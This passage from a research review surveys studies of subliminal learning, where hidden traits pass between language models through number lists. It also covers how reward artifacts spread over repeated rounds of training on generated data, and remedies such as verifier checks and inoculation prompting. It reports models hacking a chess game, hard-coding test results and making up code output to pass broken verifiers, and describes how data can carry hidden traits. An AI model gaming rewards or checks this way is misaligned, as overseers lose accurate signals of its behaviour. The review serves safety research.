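A toy model shows how a preference for owls can travel with the numbers. Suppose a model with weights $w$ has a tendency $a\cdot w$ to name owls and a tendency $b\cdot w$ to write some particular number, where $a$ and $b$ have length 1. Adding $\varepsilon a$ to the weights creates a teacher whose owl tendency is higher by $\varepsilon$ and whose number tendency has shifted by $\varepsilon(a\cdot b)$. A student that corrects its number tendency to match adds $\varepsilon(a\cdot b)\,b$ to its own weights, and its owl tendency rises by

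$$\varepsilon(a\cdot b)^2.$$

If the overlap $a\cdot b$ is 0.1, this one number passes on 1% of the teacher's preference. An overlap of −0.1 also passes on 1%, because the sign cancels. The effects of thousands of different numbers can add up to a substantial preference.

A student with a different base model has its own overlap, $a'\cdot b'$, and its owl tendency changes by $\varepsilon(a\cdot b)(a'\cdot b')$ instead. If the two models' overlaps are unrelated, this product is negative about as often as positive, so the contributions from many numbers mostly cancel. If the models have learned somewhat similar associations, a little of the preference transfers.

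The theorem guarantees only the direction of a single small training step, while real training takes thousands. It also doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated transfer outside language by training a small image classifier to imitate another. The student learned to recognize handwritten digits, although its training included no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

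When the student is a language model, it often sees only the tokens that the teacher sampled. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2026) notes that hidden transfer is expected when the student matches the teacher's full probabilities, but is more puzzling with sampled tokens. Part of the explanation is that tokens sampled from the teacher's unaltered probabilities give the same gradient on average as the full probabilities, but with much more noise. A student trained on samples should therefore need far more data.

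### What carries the signal

Most of the effect may come from a small share of the numbers. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to positions called divergence tokens, where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the teacher's prompt acts roughly like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar one. A steering vector is a fixed direction that changes a model's behavior when added to its internal activations.

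Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the links between animals and numbers have any meaning. A cat lover, for example, might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise strengthened transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B, although it should have drowned out meaningful links. Meaningless quirks that teacher and student share can therefore carry a preference. The experiment doesn't prove that these quirks account for most of the transfer in a model without added noise.

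Hadley and Gultepe also complicate the steering-vector account. They found that students of teachers steered with a vector learned to imitate that vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, even when they picked up the preference just as well. Blank and colleagues used prompted teachers and different models, so both results may hold for the models tested.

Using a model to examine the data may reveal effects that reading it doesn't. When teachers were steered with a vector, the average gradient that their number lists produced in the original model correlated with that vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) takes another approach, optimizing a piece of text to describe the effect.

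### Low-rank fine-tuning and the system prompt

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it,

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, the rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that hidden transfer depends on this method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists from teachers with various favorite animals. For wolves, the untrained model's rate was 8.9%. After training, it was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, produced no transfer.

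The effect also depended on the system prompt. The students had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which names the model. At rank 32, the rate was 50.4% with that prompt, 19.9% with a similar prompt naming ChatGPT, and 12.9% with no system prompt. In tests with other animals, most of the effect remained when the researchers applied the LoRA correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen". The effect disappeared when they applied the correction everywhere except at that word.

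Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, repeated the rank experiment and traced the pattern to two training choices, the learning rate and the amount of data. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. With a suitable rate, low ranks acquired the trait from 10,000 lists. Rank 256 and full fine-tuning acquired it only with more data, and full fine-tuning approached the LoRA results as the dataset grew toward a million lists.

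Repeating the same lists was less effective than adding new ones. Forty passes through 10,000 lists never matched two passes through 25,800. This fits the idea of divergence tokens, since repeating a list adds no new divergence tokens.

The claim that hidden transfer is a LoRA artifact seems too strong, though full fine-tuning needs far more data. A million short lists is perhaps tens of millions of tokens, far fewer than the 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3. Feng's experiments do not refute the dependence on the system prompt, which could limit the harm in products that use a different prompt from the one in training.

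Feng also found that a student can acquire a trait before it appears in the student's answers. In one run with full fine-tuning, the student almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand steps, yet the probability of that answer rose steadily from the start. The usual sampling settings hid the rise because they discard unlikely tokens. A developer who only reads a student's answers could miss a trait at this stage.

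### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether transfer requires the teacher and student to have the same starting weights. They used small open models, including several versions of Pythia-160M that differ in random starting weights, training data order or both. The public versions meant to differ only in starting weights turned out to share them, so the researchers trained two new models with different starting weights.

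Teacher models were fine-tuned to prefer an animal, and student models were trained under many settings on numbers the teachers generated. Control students were trained on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how often a student was more likely to name the animal than every control and, in those cases, the typical increase in probability over a matched control.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control (%) | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
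|---|---|---|
| *Pythia:* same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| *OLMo-1B:* same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| Different starting weights and training data | 37 | 2.5 |
| *Pythia and OLMo:* different architectures | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so it doesn't require shared starting weights, but it was much weaker between different models. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning, which is further evidence against the LoRA explanation.

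Some of the signal was in simple number frequencies. The researchers counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. Between copies of the same model, these lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Simple frequencies probably matter less in larger chat models, because shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in earlier experiments on them.

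Giving the student a different base model from its teacher protected less against transfer under on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of the 30 such pairs tested. In 13 of them, the student acquired a stronger preference than it did from a teacher that shared its base model.

The signal in this route can be partly read, because the teacher assigns a probability to the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues scored only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded animal names, transfer fell sharply. In this setting, a filter that checks only the text misses much of what the student learns from.

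*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separated the teacher from the source of the text. It found that the teacher determines which direction the student moves and the data determines how far. Text from a harmless model may therefore still be unsafe if a misaligned teacher supplies the probabilities.

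### Learning a trait from a judge's scores

A student can pick up a trait without seeing any text or token probabilities from the model that has it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small student models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. A copy of the same base model, with a preference for some animal, gave each list a single score, the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that list. In each group of eight lists, reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

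To isolate the preference, the researchers paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. They compared how likely the two students were to name each animal. The effect follows from the same kind of covariance that Soubki and colleagues use to explain hitchhiking traits. The student's preference shifts if the judge tends to give higher scores to lists that, when reinforced, also make the student more likely to name the judge's animal.

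Of 46 usable combinations of model, animal pair and other settings, 17 showed statistically reliable transfer, always toward the judge's animal. The effects were tiny. The relative likelihood of the two animal names differed between the paired students by about 2–18%, and the students' sampled answers hardly changed. The transfer fairly clearly came from the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. In two combinations, removing only that part eliminated the transfer, although the students still changed as much overall.

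None of the 46 combinations with judges from another model family showed reliable transfer, and neither did any of the 16 tests with larger judges, including judges from the student's own family. When Kim and Choi used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, six of twelve combinations showed reliable transfer at the end of training, but in two of those six the student moved away from the judge's preference.

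These judges were unusual because their scores were exact probabilities. In two combinations, replacing the scores with their rank order made no detectable difference, so the precise values may not matter. But a judge that gives grades from 1 to 10 would produce many ties and probably pass on less of the trait. If the effect holds for ordinary judges, a hidden trait could move from a generator into a reward model trained from the same base, and from there into the next generator, though nobody has tested that sequence.

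### Teachers that got their trait from a reward

Most of the teachers in these experiments got their trait from a prompt or from fine-tuning on examples. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing one that got it from a reward. The researchers used a chess environment in which the model faces an engine and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector optimized for a reward that combined wins with a judge's rating of how seriously the model had hacked the game. The steered teacher won 90.6% of its games.

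The teacher then wrote 100,000 number lists, and the researchers trained three fresh copies of Qwen3.6-27B on them. These students tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered with random vectors, tried in at most 7.3% of episodes. With 64 episodes per student, the individual rates are uncertain by several points, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

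This is good evidence that a tendency to cheat can travel through data with no visible cheating in it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reward tuning, because the reward was designed to favor hacking rather than overvaluing it by mistake. The optimization also changed only one steering vector, not the teacher's weights. If hidden transfer works partly by copying such vectors, this teacher's trait may have been unusually easy to pass on. A limited literature search found no test with a teacher whose weights had been trained by reinforcement learning against a flawed learned reward.

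The chess students also learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry more information than sampled text. In another of the paper's experiments, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, while one trained on sampled text explained none.

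Sampled text can be enough to transfer an ability when the student already has some of it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B counted letters correctly 27.3% of the time. After training on general answers from a teacher that had practiced counting, it reached 44.1%, compared with 26.6% after training on answers from the original model. A student from the Nemotron family gained almost nothing from the teacher's data. Artifacts may be more like letter counting than like the random network, because reward tuning often amplifies habits the base model already has.

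Of the traits tested so far, a preference for certain answer letters in multiple-choice questions is among the closest to a formatting habit. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports hidden transfer of this preference in seven of eight models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* reports that researchers can't yet reliably predict which traits a training process will pass on.

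The risk therefore depends largely on how developers build the next model. DeepSeek-V4 learned to match several tuned experts through on-policy distillation. If it and the experts all started from the same weights, that setup combines the conditions under which hidden transfer is strongest. K2-Horizon learned from other companies' models, so hidden transfer is probably weaker, though readable traces could still get through. Countdown-Code's clean result also came from students and a teacher in different model families, so it doesn't show that deleting every cheat would be enough within one family.

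A direct test of transfer would be to tune two copies of one checkpoint, the first with a reward that overvalues compliments and the second with a corrected reward. Each tuned model would write code or number lists, and a fresh copy of the checkpoint would train on each model's outputs. If the student trained on the first model's outputs then complimented users more often than the second student, the artifact would have transferred through data with no visible trace of it.

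## Whether artifacts fade or grow over repeated rounds

A student trained on a generator's outputs may generate training data itself, so an artifact can pass through many rounds of training. Whether it fades or grows depends mainly on how developers choose the outputs for each round. A rare artifact will probably disappear eventually if they choose at random, but it will become more common if they choose by a score that overvalues it.

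### Random sampling

Suppose a feature appears in a share $q$ of a model's outputs. The next model trains on $N$ of those outputs, chosen at random, and reproduces the feature at exactly the rate in its sample. The expected rate stays at $q$ over repeated rounds, but the actual rate varies randomly, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$ per round. If the rate reaches 0 or 1, it stays there, because every later sample will contain either no examples of the feature or nothing else.

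Because the expected rate doesn't change, the chance of ending at 100% equals the starting rate. A feature that starts at 1% eventually disappears in 99% of such chains and reaches 100% in the other 1%. The same drift removes rare cases in the early stage of model collapse.

Drift is slow when the datasets are large. With 1,000 examples per round, a feature found in 1% of them takes about 110 rounds on average to disappear or spread to every example. With 100,000 examples, it takes about 11,000 rounds. At that larger size, if 21% of answers open with a compliment, that share would typically move by about 0.1 percentage points per round, so drift won't remove a common artifact in any realistic number of rounds.

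### Selection by a score

Many image services show a user four pictures for each prompt and let the user pick one to enlarge. At least one public dataset consists of pictures that users picked this way. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze what happens when each new model trains on such picks. In their model, the user sees $K$ outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. When $K$ is large, the next model's distribution is

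$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

This is the same tilt that reward tuning produces, even though the new model only imitates the selected outputs and never receives a reward. After $t$ rounds, the result matches one round of KL-penalized tuning with $\beta=1/t$.

Averaging $e^{r}$ over the new distribution shows how the reward changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

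The average reward rises as long as some outputs score higher than others. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any $K$ of at least 2, the expected reward rises to the highest value initially available and its variance falls to zero. In the limit, only the top-scoring outputs remain, in their original proportions to one another, so any artifact they all share will appear in every output.

Suppose a feature adds 0.5 points to an output's score, and outputs with and without it otherwise score alike. Each round multiplies the feature's odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, so ten rounds multiply them by $e^{5}$, or about 148. A feature that starts in 1% of outputs is then in about 60% of them.

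Those figures apply when users choose among a great many outputs. With four outputs, the rate after ten rounds is about 26%, and with two it is about 8%. Growth is slower with fewer outputs because often none of them has the feature.

### Mixing in real data

Developers rarely train only on generated data. Let $\rho$ be the share of real data in each round, and suppose the feature's rate in that data stays at 1%. With many outputs to choose from, the rate in the next round is

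$$q_{t+1}=0.01\,\rho+(1-\rho)\,\frac{q_t\,e^{\delta}}{1-q_t+q_t\,e^{\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ is the bonus. The table shows what happens with a bonus of 0.5.

| Round | No real data | 20% real data | 50% real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 11% | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 18% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Eventually | 100% | 50% | 2.6% |

The two mixtures end up so far apart because there is a threshold between them. While the feature is rare, selection multiplies its rate by about $e^{\delta}$, and only a share $1-\rho$ of the next dataset comes from the selected outputs. The feature can therefore spread on its own if $(1-\rho)\,e^{\delta}>1$, which means

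$$\rho<1-e^{-\delta}.$$

For a bonus of 0.5, the threshold is 39% real data. With 20% real data, the feature would reach 49% even if the real data contained none of it. With 50%, the feature would die out if the real data contained none of it. Because the real data does contain some examples, which selection keeps amplifying, the rate settles at 2.6%. The rate changes gradually around the threshold, settling near 8% with exactly 39% real data.

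A larger bonus takes more real data to contain. The 0.18-point lead that annotators gave to jargon requires about 16% real data, while a two-point bonus requires 86%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a related guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of the bonus. If selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference data, however many rounds follow. The threshold is $1/K$ because, as in best-of-n selection, no kind of output can become more than $K$ times as common in one round.

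This simplified model assumes that every new model learns its dataset perfectly, that the bonus never changes, and that the real data stays clean, though clean data is doubtful for text from the web. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, relax the second assumption by letting users' tastes drift toward whatever the model produces. When models train only on generated data, a kind of output with a large enough early lead takes over, and users' preferences settle on it. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end point wherever it starts. People could therefore come to like an artifact because they see so much of it, and comparing the reward with their current taste would no longer reveal it.

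### Images chosen by a classifier

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, a simulated user kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an airplane, airplanes displaced the other nine classes within ten rounds.

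A second reward, the classifier's confidence in its best guess whatever the class, is closer to a real mistake because nobody intended it to favor any kind of object. But some classes are easier to recognize than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the mix stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose at first and then leveled off.

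This experiment measured the share of each class among the pictures, as well as the score. A shift in those shares is closer to a loss of variety than to an added artifact such as oversaturated color, but it shows selection amplifying a preference that the reward's designers didn't intend.

### Traits in language models

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of both dynamics in language models. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, then trained a series of models on one another's outputs. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

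In the first set of experiments, each cycle restarted from the original model and trained it on unselected outputs. Small datasets gave erratic results. A model that began with 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more superstitious when each cycle used 30 or 40 new examples. With 26 starting examples instead, the trait nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. With 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, a mystical, gushing tone stayed about constant. These results are roughly what drift would produce, although with so little data, differences in how well each model learned probably matter too.

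Training on free-form documents instead of chat answers amplified a trait in only 12 of 270 trials. With both documents and chat answers, amplification usually made the writing worse, and the most superstitious model ended up producing mostly emojis.

The researchers then used DPO to imitate users who always like the newest version best, with answers from the latest model as the preferred ones and answers from the original model as the rejected ones. When each cycle continued from the previous weights, traits reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

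The benefit of restarting is somewhat surprising, because a restart wouldn't help in the worked example, where the selected data carries the feature forward and the new model learns it perfectly. But a real training run moves a model only so far from its starting weights, which probably limits how strong the feature can get in one cycle. Continuing from the previous weights removes that limit.

Roe and colleagues measured the traits directly, so their results are more relevant to artifacts than a score would be. But the preference they used always favored the newest outputs. A learned reward that overvalues one habit might produce different results, particularly if it penalizes the incoherent writing that accompanied some of the growth.

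### Retraining the reward model

The bonus for an artifact can shrink if developers keep correcting the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a small generator answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a large "gold" reward model, standing in for people, picked the better answers. A much smaller reward model was trained on those picks, and the generator was then tuned against it with reinforcement learning. The next round's comparisons therefore included the outputs that had exploited the previous reward model.

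The best approach was to keep the comparisons from every round and restart the generator from its supervised fine-tuned checkpoint each time. The small reward model's scores moved closer to the gold scores, and the generator's outputs earned higher gold scores. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

When each round continued from the latest generator, the generator overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting each round from weights partway between the previous starting weights and the tuned ones helped on average, but the worst runs still did badly.

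Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to a loss of variety. To see why this would matter, suppose an artifact has spread to 99.99% of answers, and a corrected reward model now penalizes it. A batch of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of containing even one without the artifact, so reinforcement learning has almost nothing better to reward until a restart brings such answers back.

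The experiment reports only the two kinds of score. A low gold score could come from padding, repetition or something else, so the results don't show which artifacts spread or whether any disappeared.

### Errors that the verifier accepts

Repeated filtering can also leave a flaw in place without amplifying it. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied a system in which a cheap student model answers questions and a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. A teacher replaces the rejected answers, and the student trains on the replacements. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts goes to the user and never gets corrected.

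Let $q_0$ be the student's initial error rate and $b_0$ the share of its wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If training removes only the errors that the verifier catches, the error rate for users can't fall below

$$q_0\,b_0.$$

An error that the verifier missed in one round would then remain permanently. In practice, learning to fix one error may also fix similar ones that the verifier missed, so the floor could be lower.

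The researchers tested this with a simulated classification task in which $q_0$ was 44% and $b_0$ was 76%, for a predicted floor of 33%. After eight rounds, the error rate for users had fallen from 33% to 25%. When the student also trained on its own accepted answers, including mistakes, the rate fell only to 30%. A perfect verifier brought it to zero. The existence of some floor follows almost directly from the simulation's design, but the gap between 25% and 30% is more informative because it measures how much reusing accepted mistakes raises the error rate.

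Experiments with real language models did not demonstrate the floor, because the training made every student tested worse. With a 7-billion-parameter student on school mathematics, the true error rate ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. This comes from one training run, so the path of the true error is uncertain, but the gap between the true error and the estimate is far too large to be noise.

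The same verifier accepted 12% of wrong answers from a student with half a billion parameters and 55% from one with 14 billion, presumably because better students make subtler mistakes. This result could matter more over many rounds, because a filter that works on the current generator may let through a larger share of the next one's errors. The study measured wrong answers but didn't track whether any particular feature became more common among them.

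### Several models and several judges

Models also train on each other's outputs, which can change the effect of selection. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained two image generators on a mixture of real photographs and selected generated images. Simulated users preferred warm colors for one generator and cool colors for the other. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the 8,000 in each round of the warm generator's training, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%.

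The extra selection raised the warm generator's warm-color score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool generator, but lowered the score when the share was larger. Some of the added images came from the cool generator, so more selection also meant more training on images made to suit a preference for cool colors. The added images also cut the share of real photographs from 50% to 40%, which makes it harder to attribute the change to selection alone.

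Color is a realistic example of an artifact, and these scores depend directly on it. But the researchers report average scores rather than how common warm images became, so the result is only indirect evidence about color. The result suggests that artifacts could partly cancel out when companies share data and their rewards have opposite biases. If the rewards share a bias, as the commercial judges that favored flattery seem to, sharing data would probably do little to reduce the artifacts.

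Two groups can also select outputs from the same model. In Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues' *The Alignment Game* (2025), a developer first filters the outputs, and the public then decides which of the released ones to share and keep. If both groups give their top rating to some of the same outputs, only those survive in the long run. Otherwise, the public's preferences determine which of the developer's top-rated outputs survive. Public dislike of an artifact would therefore remove it only if at least one of the developer's top-rated outputs lacked it. The theory assumes endless rounds, fixed preferences and selected data that eventually far outweighs the original data.

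### Hidden traits along a chain

Selection can act directly on an artifact only if the artifact affects the score. It can't act directly on a trait hidden in unrelated data, so we might expect the trait to fade. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the first model on text about owls. Each later model started as a fresh copy of Qwen, before any owl training, and was trained only on number lists from the previous model.

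The first model, trained on owl text, mentioned owls in all its answers to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation, when the training data changed to numbers. It then fell more slowly and was still 21.1% in the tenth generation, whereas the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

The trait faded even less in the models' activations. The researchers measured how far each model's activations had moved from the original model's toward those of models trained on owl text. By the tenth generation, this shift was still 57.5% as large as in the first model. When they removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, yet the shift remained on every test question. Adding one of these models' shifts to the original model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. A developer who tested only without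 that prompt would have missed the trait.

These results come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their first models produced plenty of usable number lists. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait eventually vanishes or settles at a low level. The experiment tracked a trait instead of a score, but the trait came from fine-tuning on examples, and the researchers did not use a reward to select the lists.

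Over the last five generations, the rate of owl mentions fell by about 7% of its value per round. If a rare, visible habit faded at that pace, a bonus of less than 0.1 points would reverse the decline, provided each round used strong selection and no real data.

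## Remedies at each stage and what they leave behind

Developers can intervene when they train the reward, when they check the generator's answers and when they train the next model. A better reward makes artifacts less likely to spread in the generator's outputs, and better checking keeps more of them out of the dataset. Methods at the third stage leave the artifacts in the dataset and try to stop the next model from learning them. Most experiments test only one of these stages, so a remedy that works in an experiment may still leave artifacts that the next model can learn.

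### Teaching a reward model which qualities matter

Developers rarely know all of a reward model's biases, so they can't simply list them and correct each one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces Crome, a method that doesn't need such a list. A language model identifies the qualities that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites existing answers to make one of those qualities better or worse. Crome then trains the reward model to prefer the better version.

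Crome also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. If two answers explain why the sky is blue and the question is about cooking pasta, both are useless, however well formatted one of them is. The reward model should therefore give them the same score. For a score difference $\Delta$, the loss on such a pair is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

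which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 1.13 if one answer leads by two points.

On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, a preference model based on Gemma-2-9B chose correctly 81.2% of the time with ordinary training. It reached 82.5% with the method that Liu and colleagues had used against their planted prefix, and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the gain over the earlier method came from questions about safety and reasoning. A Bradley-Terry reward model improved less, from 83.5% to 85.5%, and on difficult chat comparisons it scored lower with Crome than with the earlier method (65.8% against 69.2%).

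The researchers also used the reward models for best-of-n selection and had GPT-4 compare the selected answers. Excluding ties, Crome's choice beat the earlier method's about two-thirds of the time at both n = 4 and n = 32, so its advantage didn't shrink as selection became stronger. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it changes the generator and can make a rare exploit common.

Crome also depends on the language model that does the rewriting. If that model misjudges quality, the reward model will learn the same mistake. The rewriting model's style could also become a spurious feature. That style appears in the preferred answer when a rewrite improves the original and in the rejected answer when a rewrite degrades it, so improvements and degradations need to be about equally common to keep style alone from predicting which answer is preferred.

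### When correcting one bias feeds another

Removing one bias can push a generator toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. At the strongest setting, ten extra tokens lowered the score by 0.8 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with that lead wins 69% of comparisons, so the penalty discourages phrases like "I'm not certain, but".

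The penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed in the runs without a penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty was responsible. The rise in confidence seems too small to explain such a large loss of accuracy, so the penalty may also have removed words that helped the model find the answer.

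Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed test set can reliably show whether a correction like this has worked, even if the test includes the true reward. The tilting formula suggests this is because tuning multiplies the generator's starting probabilities, and a fixed set of answers may contain no information about them. In the proof, the same corrected reward model improves one generator and makes another worse, while every score on the test set stays the same.

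One published method for removing length bias cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled answers to many prompts. In tuning, however, an answer competes with other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction left all four of the newest reward models favoring shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

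The remedy is to tune or select outputs with each of the old and corrected rewards, then compare the outputs' true quality and other traits. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none had enough reported evidence of this kind to show that it had removed a bias cleanly. This matters for distillation because the student trains on the tuned outputs, so a length correction could replace padded training answers with short, overconfident ones.

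### Checking the verifier against the truth

Checking every answer thoroughly may be impractical, but developers might be able to do a thorough check now and then. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on arithmetic problems with long decimals, where a program can compute the right answer. They trained two small models with verifiers they had deliberately broken. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but accepting wrong answers that had a particular feature did more lasting damage.

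One verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with it and kept mostly sound reasoning, but their accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python" instead, the models learned to write code and make up its output, and their accuracy collapsed.

Replacing the broken verifier with a perfect one on every tenth training step rescued most of the stalled runs but only slowed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required using the perfect verifier on every second step.

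Even the rescued models usually kept saying "Certainly". Once every answer contains the word, the broken verifier rewards them all equally, so the model learns only from the steps with the perfect verifier. Those steps reward correct arithmetic and don't discourage the word. A student trained on the rescued generator's answers would probably learn both the good arithmetic and the habit.

To predict which habits are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues measured how answers containing a given phrase scored relative to other answers to the same problem before training. For example, if one of four answers is correct, its standardized true score is 1.73 and each of the others scores −0.58, so a phrase found only in wrong answers would average −0.58. Rewarding a common phrase tended to cause collapse if its average was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative average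 usually disappeared.

By comparison, the verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of damage. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start but did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides. The errors were planted and the task was simple, but the result is a good reason to look at which errors a verifier makes as well as how often it makes them.

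### Asking for the unwanted behavior during training

Changes to the dataset, such as starting from a base model's drafts, generating fresh teacher answers or mixing in real data, can restore variety or slow the spread of an artifact, but the remaining synthetic examples still have the generator's habits. Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a student from adopting those habits by changing the prompts but not the answers.

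In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on solutions to short programming problems. Every solution passed a visible test by hard-coding the expected result, and ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to do the same. The researchers then added an instruction to each training prompt to write code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs, and tested the model without the instruction.

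The inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems. With two of the four instructions, they did better than the original model, although every training example was a cheat. The examples could still teach the model Python syntax and how to follow a request. Unrelated instructions, such as one about avoiding C#, worked much worse, so merely changing the prompt between training and use doesn't explain the result.

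The method also worked against a planted spurious feature. Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to predict ratings from restaurant reviews in which those that mentioned ambiance always had a high rating and the others always had a low one. They then tested it on reviews in which this link was reversed. Telling the model during training that ambiance meant a higher rating recovered most of the accuracy lost to the planted link. Instructions about food or shoe size recovered much less.

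A simple calculation suggests how this works. If a model gives a behavior probability $p$ under the training prompt, the loss on an example of that behavior is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to the log-odds is

$$-(1-p).$$

When $p$ is 1%, training pushes the log-odds up with a strength of 0.99. If an instruction has already raised $p$ to 90%, the strength is only 0.10, and the model has little left to learn about the behavior. In line with this, instructions that produced more of the behavior before training usually gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. But the instructions produced no cheating in the original Qwen model and still protected it, so this calculation can't fully explain the protection.

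Developers can add the instruction to every example without labeling the bad ones, because adding it to clean data caused no significant loss of task performance. They still need to know which behavior to ask for, and the wording can matter a lot. In a test on sycophancy, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective. Preliminary results suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training.

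### Behavior that returns with the right prompt

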